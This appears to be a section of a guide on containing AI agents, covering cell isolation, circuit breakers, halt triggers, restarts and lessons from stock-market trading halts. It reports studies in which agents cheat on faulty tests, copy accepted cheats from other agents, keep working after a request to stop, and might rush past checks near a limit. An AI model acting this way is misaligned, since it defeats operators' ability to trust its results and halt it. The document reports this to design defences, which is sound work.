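Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. One large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Google has since promised to copy this kind of data in stages, with enough time to detect errors.

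A company that runs agents in 50 isolated cells can still break all of them by sending a faulty prompt, permission rule or model version to every cell at once. It is safer to update one cell, wait a day, and then update 5, 15 and finally the remaining 29. If customers are spread evenly across the cells, an error that appears on the first day affects only 2% of them.

Waiting between stages helps only if the agents use what has changed. Google released the code two weeks before the outage, but nothing triggered the fault in that time. Each stage should therefore include a test task that uses the new rule or tool.

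Operators can't stage the rollout of their suppliers' changes. In February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter, and customers in several US regions and on the global service had errors for about two hours. Running different Gemini models in different cells would not have helped, because all Gemini models share that filter.

### The same mistake in every cell

Fifty agents with the same model and prompt may all misread an instruction in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much one sentence can matter. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that only code written to cheat could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

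When agents were told in a further sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they worked alone and had seen no one else cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. At these rates, adding it to a shared prompt would raise the number of cheating agents in 50 cells from about 3 to 22, even if each cell had its own credentials.

A shared limit on deletions can restrict the damage when the same mistake occurs in many cells at once, but it makes all the cells depend on one counter.

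Staggering the work also helps. A nightly clean-up could start in one cell at midnight and in the others at 2 a.m., after a program has checked that the first cell deleted a normal number of records.

Using different models might make the failures less alike. In Vaid's tests, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But different models may still misread the same ambiguous instruction, and the company has to test and maintain each one.

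### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads, using 12 networks of 256 agents that all ran the same OpenAI model. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and could see the code six neighbours submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

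On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. But on the second, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the 44% is not a general rate of spread. Smaller experiments that controlled exactly what each agent saw are better evidence that exposure causes cheating. For example, showing GPT-4.1 one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

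These agents influenced each other through shared records, without needing access to one another's systems. Agents in separate cells could do the same through a shared code repository, memory or chat channel. Each cell should have its own repository, memory and chat channel, and anything that agents in several cells need to read should be read-only for all of them.

Rejecting a bad action may not stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. A gateway that blocks an action in one cell should therefore keep the details in an operator log that other agents cannot read. Removing rejected cheats from the record seems likely to help, but Vaid did not test this.

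Starting a fresh agent for each task may also limit the spread of bad behavior. When agents continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. All these tasks involved programming with a faulty test, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that delete records or make payments.

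### What isolation costs

Separate cells need many credentials. If each of 50 cells has one for reading, one for writing and one for backups, the company has to manage 150 instead of 3. At that scale, a program has to issue and renew them. That program can reach every cell, so agents must not be able to control it.

Cells also need more idle capacity than a shared pool. Eight workers that share all the work can lose one without an outage if each normally runs at no more than 87.5% of its capacity, so together they can handle seven workers' full load. If they are split into isolated pairs, each can run at only 50% because it must be able to take over its partner's work, which reduces the total to four workers' full load. A company that accepts an outage in one cell can keep less in reserve. Calls to an AI model usually cost the same in any cell, so most of the extra expense is for servers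 and databases.

AWS doesn't recommend cells for every system. A small company can get much of the benefit from three accounts, one each for testing, the live system and backups. Grigorev saved at most $10 a month by combining his projects. The loss took his platform offline for a day, and he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill.

### A task that crosses cells

When a task involves more than one cell, AWS recommends sending requests between cells through the normal router instead of letting the cells call each other directly. If many tasks involve several cells, the boundary is probably in the wrong place. For example, subsidiaries that always need joint invoices belong in the same cell.

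Suppose a customer moves abroad and its records have to go from cell 12 to cell 31. An agent that could write to both cells could do this quickly, but a mistake could damage the records of 40 customers. AWS's method for moving customers suggests a safer sequence:

1. A person approves the move, and the control plane issues a credential that can only read this customer's records in cell 12 and expires after an hour.
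2. A program uses it to export the records to a temporary folder.
3. The agent in cell 31 imports them with its own credential. Cell 12 still holds the official version.
4. A program compares the two versions, for example to confirm that both contain the same 4,000 orders.
5. The control plane briefly blocks changes to the customer's records, copies any recent ones and switches the router to cell 31.
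6. After 30 days, a job in cell 12 deletes the old version, subject to the usual scope cap.

Neither agent can write to both cells. If the import goes wrong, it can damage the records in cell 31, but the customer's originals remain in cell 12.

A change that every cell needs, such as a new tax rate, can roll out in stages as 50 separate tasks. For a company-wide sales report, each cell can send its totals to a reporting database, and the agent needs to read only that database. The totals are best sent as numbers in a fixed format, because free text could carry malicious instructions or a bad example from one cell to an agent in another.

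## Designing automatic halts and restarts

A rate limit only slows a faulty agent, whereas an automatic halt stops it without waiting for a person to notice. This lowers N, the number of actions in the bound.

### The software circuit breaker

Michael Nygard, in *Failure Comes in Flavors*, a set of slides from 2008, presents the software circuit breaker as a cure for a common habit, which is to repeat a failed network call at once. Faults tend to last for minutes or hours, so the next attempt usually meets the same fault. It also ties up the caller and adds load to a service that may already be struggling. A circuit breaker sits between the two and has three states:

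| State | What happens to a call | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The call goes through. A success resets the failure count to zero and a failure adds one. | The count reaches a threshold, and the breaker opens. |
| Open | The call fails at once, without reaching the service. | A cooling-off period ends, and the breaker becomes half-open. |
| Half-open | The next call goes through as a trial. | A success closes the breaker. A failure opens it for another cooling-off period. |

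*Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) gives a short example in which the breaker opens, and blocks further calls, after five failures. Suppose a program calls a service once a second while the service is down for ten minutes. Without a breaker, the program makes 600 failed calls. With Fowler's threshold and a 60-second wait before each trial call, it makes 14 failed calls, five before the breaker opens and nine as trials.

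The threshold can also be a failure rate, such as 50%, or vary with the type of error. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only failures within a recent period, so occasional errors spread over a week don't trip the breaker.

### When the caller is the danger

Nygard's design protects a caller and a failing service from each other, but an agent can go wrong while the service is working perfectly. The PocketOS deletion returned no error, so a breaker that counted errors would have stayed closed. In Fowler's program, a success resets the failure count, so an agent that repeatedly failed four times and then succeeded once would never trip the breaker either. A breaker for agents has to count suspicious actions whether or not they succeed, and a success shouldn't reset the count.

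Waiting 60 seconds may let a service recover, but it does little for a misdirected agent, which still has the same wrong instruction. If the breaker allowed one trial action a minute and each looked like a success, the agent would soon be back at full speed. Even if every trial failed the check, the agent could take 1,440 wrong actions a day. After a destructive fault, the breaker should therefore stay open until a person closes it.

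Nygard also expects the calling program to handle a refused call, for example by switching off a feature. An agent may respond by trying another tool, so the breaker belongs at the gateway or in the harness and has to cover every tool that can cause the same loss.

The second edition of Nygard's *Release It!* has a separate pattern, the governor, for automation that is itself the danger. DevPath's *Governor*, a course text based on the book, explains that a governor tracks recent actions and slows further ones in the unsafe direction. For example, an agent might shut down the first ten servers in an hour at full speed, the next ten at one a minute, and any more at one every ten minutes. Starting servers is safe for the service but costs money, so it needs a governor too, with a higher range. People should get an alert when the agent leaves its normal range. A governor works well with a circuit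 breaker because slowing the agent reduces what it can do before the breaker opens.

### What should trigger a halt

No single trigger catches every fault. The settings below are only illustrations:

| Trigger | Example setting | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 100 deletions in 5 minutes | Slow damage, or one very large action |
| Identical calls | The same call 3 times in 10 | Reworded calls and long cycles |
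| Refusals | 5 refused calls in 10 minutes | Wrong actions that the rules allow |
| Failed repairs | 2 failed repairs of one service in an hour | An agent that moves from service to service |
| No improvement | Error rate no lower 10 minutes after a change | Changes that improve the number but harm the system |

A volume trigger is the simplest way to halt an agent automatically, but it also stops legitimate bulk jobs. Choosing a threshold that lets those jobs through is a separate problem.

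To find identical calls, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each tool name and its arguments. Its formula reports a loop when two calls i and j have the same hash and are at most W calls apart:

**hash(action i) = hash(action j), with i < j and j − i ≤ W**

With a window of ten calls (W = 10), an agent that checks twice in a row whether a build has finished is flagged as looping. A looser rule in the guide waits for k identical calls, and harmless status checks can have their own limit. Missed loops are harder to fix than these false alarms. A new timestamp changes a call's hash, so the repeat goes undetected, and an agent that cycles through 12 different calls never repeats one within the window.

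A limit on steps per task, such as 50, catches loops of any form, but only at the fiftieth step. Some projects have no such limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that flagged 74 possible endless loops, of which reviewers confirmed 68. In 47 of those, nothing limited the retries, tool calls or messages between agents. One assistant's loop had no limit of its own and continued or stopped depending on what the model returned. The scan doesn't show how many loops it missed.

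*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes triggers for a circuit breaker on agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers. The breaker opens after repeated refusals, after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. It then hands the problem to a person.

Repeated refusals of an agent's actions can mean that someone has hijacked the agent with malicious text, or that it is stuck. They can also mean that an operator wrote a rule badly, in which case halting the agent stops good work. A halt triggered by repeated refusals does not stop an agent that finds a harmful action the rules allow.

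Counting failed repairs suits the paper's example, in which an agent keeps restarting a service that fails because of the database behind it. Every restart command succeeds, so an ordinary breaker would detect no fault. With the setting in the table, the agent would stop after the second restart that left the service broken. The count has to be tied to something that stays the same across restarts, though, because Kubernetes gives each replacement copy of a program a new name, and a counter tied to individual copies would reset every time.

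For the third trigger, the system records the signal before the change and checks it again later. If 20% of requests fail before a restart and 20% still fail ten minutes afterwards, the agent should not try again. The waiting time has to suit the repair, because a large database may need an hour to recover. The check also needs a second measure, such as the number of successful requests, because an agent could reduce failed requests to zero by blocking all customers.

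Podala Narasimha did not test these triggers. The paper supports them with examples, but gives no thresholds and has no figures on how often they would catch a fault or stop legitimate work. The triggers are sensible ideas, but an operator should run them against logs from past incidents and ordinary weeks before letting them stop anything.

### Choosing what stops

A halt can cover one tool, one agent, one cell or every agent. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, warns that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. In his example, a database divides customers by the first letter of their names, and the section for A to H is overloaded. A breaker on the whole database would also cut off customers like Jane and Tracy, whose sections still work. If the breaker doesn't trip, it helps no one. The same can happen with cells if one cell's failure trips a breaker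 that covers them all.

For agents, the smallest scope that contains the cause is usually right:

| What stops | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | The tool returns wrong data or a service is failing | The agent reaches the same result another way |
| One agent and its sub-agents | One task has gone wrong | Another agent has the same fault |
| One cell | Several agents in the cell misbehave, or nobody knows which one is at fault | Customers in that cell lose service |
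| All agents | The fault is in a shared prompt, model or credential | Everything stops, including useful repairs |

The system should count trips by cell and widen the halt if the same trigger fires in several cells. With 50 cells, it might stop only the affected cell at the first trip, then stop all agents with the same prompt if a third cell trips within ten minutes. If the first fault could destroy something irreplaceable, waiting for a third trip is too slow, and it is better to stop all agents at the first one and accept that some halts will be false alarms.

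The scope of a halt also has to match what the control can stop. The kill switch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit stops one agent in one session, so stopping an agent with three sessions takes three kills. The switch requires a reason for each kill, such as repeated rate-limit violations or an operator's order, and keeps a record that helps identify later which trigger fired.

### Getting the agent to stop

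The simplest halt is a message asking the agent to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this on six models in a simulated task, placing the request in a tool's output. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every time, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100 runs. In a separate test with two older OpenAI models, agents that received the request in the conversation acknowledged it in all 20 runs but finished the task every time.

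When the harness watched for the same message and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped. The design nearly guarantees this, as Munirathinam points out, but the runs confirm that the mechanism worked with all six models. The result does not cover a tool call that is already running.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested how six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, handle calls that are still running when a run is cancelled. In every framework, Khan found a case where an action took effect after the caller saw that the run had been cancelled. In Python, this happened with tools that ran on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt.

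Pausing for approval has a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, and in all five, another action requested in the same step could go ahead during the pause. In live tests on LangGraph, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had chosen tasks that tend to produce parallel actions, and on a more natural benchmark the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the real rate is probably lower. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that checks for a halt immediately before each action takes effect. A check at the start of a tool call would miss a halt issued while the tool spends 20 seconds preparing a payment. With every action routed through the gate, no action went ahead during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

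To stop an agent completely, Podala Narasimha recommends preparing a single command that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts down its process, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions. If the gateway is the agent's only route to the outside, revoking the credentials alone should prevent new actions, but calls the gateway has already passed on can still finish.

### Measuring the stopping time

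The stopping time runs from the first bad action to the last one that takes effect. Suppose an agent starts two wrong deletions a second:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first wrong deletion takes effect |
| 40 | A trigger fires |
| 45 | The gateway begins refusing calls |
| 75 | The last deletion already under way takes effect |

The stopping time is 75 seconds, and by then the agent has started about 90 deletions. Detection takes more than half of that time, so a faster trigger would help more than a faster gateway. But the last 30 seconds matter if a single call does a lot of work, because a script that deletes 400 files a second could remove another 12,000 in that time.

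The times have to come from the service that carries out the actions. The harness may report a stop at 45 seconds, but Khan's tests show why operators shouldn't rely on that figure. The bound assumes the worst case, so the operator should use the longest measured time, not the average.

Teams need to measure cleanup time separately from detection time, because they can't tell from a single combined figure how long the harm continued. *AIR* (2026), a system that responds to agent incidents automatically, took a small fraction of the agent's running time to confirm incidents. Containing and repairing them usually took about as long as the agent's own work.

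For agents that write code, delaying release can matter more than halting the agent quickly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's code out of any important system until the code passes review. If a halt then comes late, the bad code is still waiting for review and has done no harm.

### When a halt leaves work half finished

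A halt can itself cause damage, as the destructive "pauses" in cloud billing do. If a halt stops an agent after it takes $500 from one account but before it pays the money into another, the $500 is missing from both.

Hale, a software engineer, notes that a database change that takes milliseconds on a laptop can run for hours on a live database while holding an exclusive lock, which keeps other programs from using the data. If a halt ends the agent but not its database session, the lock may remain, but cancelling the session can start a long rollback.

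Stopping every agent during an outage might interrupt work that others depend on, such as restoring a backup or watching for new faults. Monitoring should run under a separate credential with read-only access, so that a general halt can leave it running. A repair agent needs a named person who can take over at once.

Each task needs a safe state, a point at which it can stop without making things worse:

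| Task | Dangerous moment | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | After the debit, before the credit | Both entries made, or neither |
| Database change | While it holds a lock | Change complete or undone, lock released |
| Bulk email | After some messages, with no record of them | A list of who has received it |
| Server replacement | Old server gone, new one not ready | Enough working servers |

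Checkpoints make it possible to return to a safe state. After each step, the harness saves what the agent has completed, what remains and the identifiers of the records involved. For the bank transfer, the checkpoint would show the debit and its reference number. The harness stores the checkpoint outside the agent's conversation because the agent itself may have failed.

A compensating action reverses the effect of a completed step, for example by paying the $500 back into the first account. This is not always a true undo, since sending a correction doesn't unsend a wrong email. Microsoft's kill switch rolls back all unfinished steps of a task by default, and its preview version can't pass them to a substitute agent. In Microsoft's example, the kill command receives only the names of the steps, so an operator should check that each has a working undo action.

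Once a halt has revoked the agent's credentials, the agent can't clean up after itself, so a separate recovery program should do it, with a credential that allows only the listed compensating actions. The program might have 30 seconds to finish or reverse a transfer before it calls a person. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets the agent itself take the smallest step needed to reach a safe state and report what it did. That is reasonable if the agent has run out of budget, but not if an attacker may control it.

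### Who may restart, and when

In August 2016 an automated system at Reddit overrode a deliberate halt. To move some configuration data, administrators had switched off the program that adds and removes servers. According to O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, an extract from Nygard's book, another system detected that the program was off and turned it back on. The program read the half-moved data and shut down nearly every server. Reddit was unavailable for about 90 minutes and slow for about another 90. Afterwards, Reddit limited the share of servers the program could shut down at a time.

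If a halt exists only as a stopped process, some other program will probably treat the stop as a failure and restart the process. A halt therefore has to be a stored state that every scheduler, deployment tool and parent agent checks before starting anything. No agent should be able to change this state.

The person who authorises a restart should be responsible for the system that the agent changes. Someone who is waiting for the agent's work has a reason to restart too early. A deputy has to be available at night, or staff will find a way round the rule. Before the restart, the person needs to know:

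- what caused the halt, and what has changed since
- which actions the agent took after the fault began
- whether anything it started is still running
- whether other agents have the same fault

If nobody can find the cause, the agent can return with read-only access while the search continues.

Cleaning up an agent's earlier work may be the slowest part of restarting it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a quarantine for code, in which staff trace everything an agent has contributed since its last known good state, remove it from every build and check it again. The same applies to the agent's notes and memory, since a wrong instruction saved there would survive the restart.

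Resuming from a checkpoint can also repeat actions. Khan found that in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, a step that had paused for approval restarted from the beginning when resumed, so a payment made earlier in that step would go out twice. Giving the payment an idempotency key or its own step would prevent the duplicate.

### Trial actions and the backlog

A circuit breaker's half-open state is a good model for restarting an agent. In Microsoft's version, the breaker closes only after several successes in a row, and one failure opens it again. For an agent, someone also has to check the result before an action counts as a success, because a wrong deletion returns no error.

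Five trials can easily miss an intermittent fault. If the fault affects one action in ten at random, all five trials will be correct 59% of the time. That chance falls to 12% with 20 trials and to about 4% with 30. Choosing trials that resemble the failed task helps more than adding trials. Once the trials succeed, the agent might work at a tenth of its normal volume for an hour, then at half, then at full volume.

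By then, a backlog has usually built up. Nygard advises queueing critical work while a breaker is open. An agent that normally handles 60 tasks an hour will have 480 waiting after an eight-hour halt. If it starts them all at once, it will trip a volume trigger of 120 an hour, and the sudden load may bring down a service that has just recovered. If it instead handles 100 tasks an hour while 60 new ones arrive, it will clear the backlog in 12 hours without tripping the trigger. Raising the trigger would be quicker, but it is risky to loosen the limit on an agent that has just failed. Before releasing the queue, staff should delete tasks that no longer make sense, such as a reminder for a meeting that has passed.

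### Rehearsing the procedure

A team can rehearse all this on a test system, with an agent that deletes dummy records at a known speed:

1. Trip each trigger in turn, and note the time of the last deletion in the database's own log.
2. Halt the agent during a slow tool call, then wait until the call would have finished and check whether its action took effect.
3. Halt it between the debit and the credit of a test transfer, and see whether the recovery program returns the money.
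4. Let the usual schedulers and deployment tools run for an hour, and check that the agent stays off.
5. Restart it with a backlog.

A halt needs a separate test against slow and broken services, because one that works only when every service responds promptly may fail during a real outage. Nygard suggests using a stand-in service built to misbehave, for example by accepting a connection and never answering, or by replying at one byte a second.

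The person on call should run the rehearsal from the written instructions, without help from whoever designed the halt. The rehearsal is worth repeating after any change to the framework, gateway or credentials. If the measured stopping time grows from 75 seconds to three minutes, the agent can take more than twice as many actions before it stops, so the team has to speed up the halt or lower the agent's rate limit.

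## What stock-market trading halts show about automatic stops

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts since 1988, and economists have studied how traders behave just before one. Their main worry is that traders who see a halt coming will hurry to trade first, which makes the halt more likely. An AI agent that can see its own limit approaching might also hurry to act before reaching it.

### Market-wide halts in the United States

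On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 508 points, or 22.6% (IEX, *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*). A presidential commission's report on the crash led exchanges to adopt trading halts (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020, *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*). The first rules stopped all trading for one hour after the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400.

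These thresholds soon became outdated. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) reports that 250 points was about 12% of the index in 1988 but only 4.5% by 1996, because share prices had risen. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points, but in October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% still set off a halt. They then switched to percentages, starting at 10%, so the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the market suddenly dropped 9% and recovered, didn't trigger a halt. As a company's data grows, a fixed cap on an agent's deletions can become outdated in the same way.

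The current rules date from 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022. They compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous close:

| Fall in the index | Between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. until the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

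Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. The exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt. They also review the rules after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped. Agent operators could review near misses too, because an agent that often comes close to a limit during normal work will probably trip it before long when nothing is wrong.

The last US market-wide halt came during the pandemic crash of 2020, according to Butler's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers Explained*, an undated guide from a broker.

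### Price bands for single shares

Pauses in single shares are much more common. US exchanges keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the widths for shares above $3. The band is 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. For a large company's share with an average price of $25, it works like this:

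1. Exchanges prevent trades below $23.75 or above $26.25.
2. If the lowest price that any seller asks drops to $23.75, a 15-second waiting period begins.
3. If buyers accept those offers or the sellers withdraw them in time, trading continues as normal.
4. Otherwise, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 of these waiting periods and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. In nearly nine out of ten cases, the problem went away without a pause.

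A gateway could similarly refuse an agent's action that exceeds a limit, let smaller actions continue, and halt the agent only if it is still trying to exceed the limit 15 seconds later. The wait is fairly safe because the excessive action never takes effect. But an agent doing damage within its limits would continue, just as a share price can fall a long way if its band moves down with it.

Exchanges are about to start trading overnight, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider price bands of 20% between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026. Trading won't pause automatically when a share's price reaches the edge of its band, but the exchange that lists the share can halt trading, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The same rule would suit an agent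 whose work can wait. If it stops at 2 a.m., it can stay off until the people who understand its task are at work.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has had many more market-wide halts than the US. The halt on 6 November 2026 was the tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Trading stops for 20 minutes if the main index falls 8%, and again if it falls 15%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). After each halt, a ten-minute auction sets a single price for each share. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

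South Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. When share futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange blocks computer-generated orders in that direction for five minutes. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports 72 sidecars across the country's two main markets by late July. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered a full halt. Sidecars do not affect ordinary orders from individual investors or trading in futures, so selling can continue, just as an agent may switch tools when one is blocked.

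Critics quoted by Lee say investors rush to place orders before a sidecar begins, and blocked orders pile up and arrive together afterwards. On 6 November the halt began at 9:03 a.m., and by 9:34, shortly after trading resumed, the exchange had imposed a sidecar, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). This fits the criticism, but bad news from the US was also pushing prices down that morning. An economist told Lee that a correction was inevitable after such a long rise.

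The US used sidecars from 1988 until 1999. Hong Kong lets trading in a large company's shares continue for five minutes within a price band, so investors can still adjust their positions.

### China's four-day rule

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known failure of a trading halt:

1. The rule took effect at the start of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.
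2. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% soon after 1 p.m. Trading resumed after the halt, and within about six minutes the fall reached 7%.
3. On Thursday 7 January the index fell 5% about 12 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, it took only about two minutes to reach 7%. The market had traded for roughly 14 minutes that day.
4. That evening, the regulator suspended the rule.

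The two thresholds were two percentage points apart, so traders returning from the first halt knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. The first two thresholds are six points apart in the US and seven in South Korea, and in both countries the second triggers only another short halt.

A group advising the SEC concluded that selling in China had increased as the fall approached 7%, because traders were trying to sell before a halt closed the market. In 2016 it recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%, but the SEC kept it at 7%. Weak economic data and a falling currency were also pushing Chinese shares down, so we can't tell from those two days how much of the fall the rule caused.

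### The magnet effect

Economists use the term magnet effect for a rush to trade before an expected halt, which pulls the price towards the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compare a model of a market that has a halt rule with the same market without one. The effect arises as follows:

1. During a halt, investors have to keep their shares whatever news arrives.
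2. As a halt becomes more likely, those who don't want this risk try to sell.
3. The price has to fall to attract buyers who are willing to hold the shares through a halt.
4. The lower price makes a halt more likely still, so more investors sell.

In the model, prices also swing more sharply as they approach the threshold. The rule can make investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risk, or better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

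Market-wide halts are too rare to test this directly, so Chen and colleagues measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, using trades in a widely used S&P 500 futures contract from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's summary of the results, reports that as the threshold got closer, price volatility rose at an accelerating rate, price moves shifted towards large falls, and trading volume rose above normal.

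All of this matches the model, but large falls also bring volatility and heavy trading in markets without halts. The market also rarely came close to a halt. Between the introduction of the single-share price bands and the SEC's review, the S&P 500 fell at least 6% on only five days, all in March 2020.

Sifat and Mohamad surveyed research on the magnet effect up to 2019 and found mixed results. Most studies had to use single shares or futures, and some used daily prices, which cannot show a rush that lasts a few minutes.

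### Short interruptions in Europe

In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two major European trading venues. Trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders all gradually declined before the trigger, the opposite of a rush to trade. When an interruption followed a price fall, the price had already begun to recover before trading stopped.

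The results were similar whether or not the venue published the price limits. If traders had been rushing to beat the limits, they should have rushed more when the limits were published. The main finding also held with more or fewer high-frequency traders present.

Clapham's results and the model by Chen and colleagues may both be right, because they concern different kinds of halt. In the model, investors sell because they fear being stuck with their shares. That risk is small when trading in one share stops for a few minutes, since investors can wait or trade something related to reduce it. A market-wide halt removes most of those alternatives, and one that lasts until the next day also exposes investors to overnight news. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

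### The four US halts of March 2020

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives a detailed account of the four US halts during the pandemic. Exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulator formed the group, with advisers from large financial firms. All four halts came at the 7% threshold:

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
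|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The market fell further after each halt but never reached 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.1% but did not reach 7%. The Working Group concluded that the thresholds had not drawn prices toward them and that the halts had calmed the market.

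The SEC agreed that the halts worked as designed and did no apparent harm, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was no normal trading beforehand to compare with. Volatility also usually declines during the morning, with or without a halt.

The early halts are weak evidence about the magnet effect for the same reason. On 16 March the market hit the threshold one second after it opened, leaving no time for a rush in regular trading. 18 March was the only day the index approached the threshold slowly, over about two hours.

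WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, which is also evidence against a magnet effect. Its members run such halts and have an interest in showing that they work. Hui Chen, the model's lead author, told Vereckey that there had been no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halt.

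The halts also failed to stop some work already in progress. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, but about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to cancel them. US trading firms now take part in tests where they must confirm that their systems can receive the messages that stop and restart trading. A company whose agents run on several platforms could require each platform to confirm that it can receive stop and restart messages.

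### Could agents rush towards a limit?

A rush to act before an automatic stop requires actors who know where the threshold is, can tell when it is close, and gain by acting first. A runaway script meets none of these conditions. An agent that can't see its limit doesn't meet them either, unless it works out the limit from earlier refusals.

An agent that sees its remaining budget meets the first two conditions, and whether it can gain by hurrying depends on what the limit counts. Suppose it has 60 files left to delete and five tool calls left before it must stop until tomorrow. It could finish by putting all 60 deletions into one script and skipping its usual checks. A limit on the number of files deleted would remove that advantage.

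Agents that share one budget are more like traders. If $30 remains and five agents each need $10, only the first three will finish. An agent that can see the shared balance has a reason to claim its $10 early, perhaps before it knows whether it needs the money. A cap on each agent reduces the problem but does not remove it if the caps add up to more than the budget.

The people who start agents may be more likely to rush than the agents are. A team that knows the department's monthly budget is almost gone could start next week's jobs today, before another team uses the rest.

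A market price can keep falling after a halt, as it did four times in March 2020, but an agent with a hard cap of 1,000 deletions cannot exceed that number, however much it rushes towards the limit. Rushing can still increase the loss within the cap. If a faulty agent would normally make 300 deletions before someone noticed, but rushes and makes all 1,000, the loss more than triples.

Hurrying also adds to the in-flight work when a separate trigger halts the agent, though a rate limit prevents most of this.

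The experiments on budget displays by Liu and colleagues and by Nabi and colleagues measured success and cost, but not whether agents took more or riskier actions as a limit approached, so they do not settle whether agents rush.

An operator could test whether a visible limit makes an agent rush by borrowing Clapham's comparison of published and unpublished limits. The agent would do the same clean-up job 50 times with a hidden limit, 50 times with the limit stated at the start, and 50 times with a running countdown. If it deletes files faster or skips more checks near the end of its allowance when it sees the countdown, the countdown is making it rush. A fourth condition, in which several agents share the allowance, would show whether competition makes the rush worse.

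Making the stop less disruptive is another way to discourage a rush. An agent loses little by waiting if the harness saves its progress and its allowance refills steadily, but it has more reason to hurry if the limit discards unfinished work or leaves it idle until the next day. The contrast between Clapham's short interruptions and China's day-long closures is consistent with this, although traders are only indirect evidence of how agents behave.

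### What the pause is for

Traders use a halt to read the news, reconsider prices and change their orders. A halt of fixed length can work because none of this requires finding a fault, but an agent's operator does have to find one. If Knight Capital's router had been halted for 15 minutes, it would have gone back to sending unwanted orders unless someone had found the fault by then.

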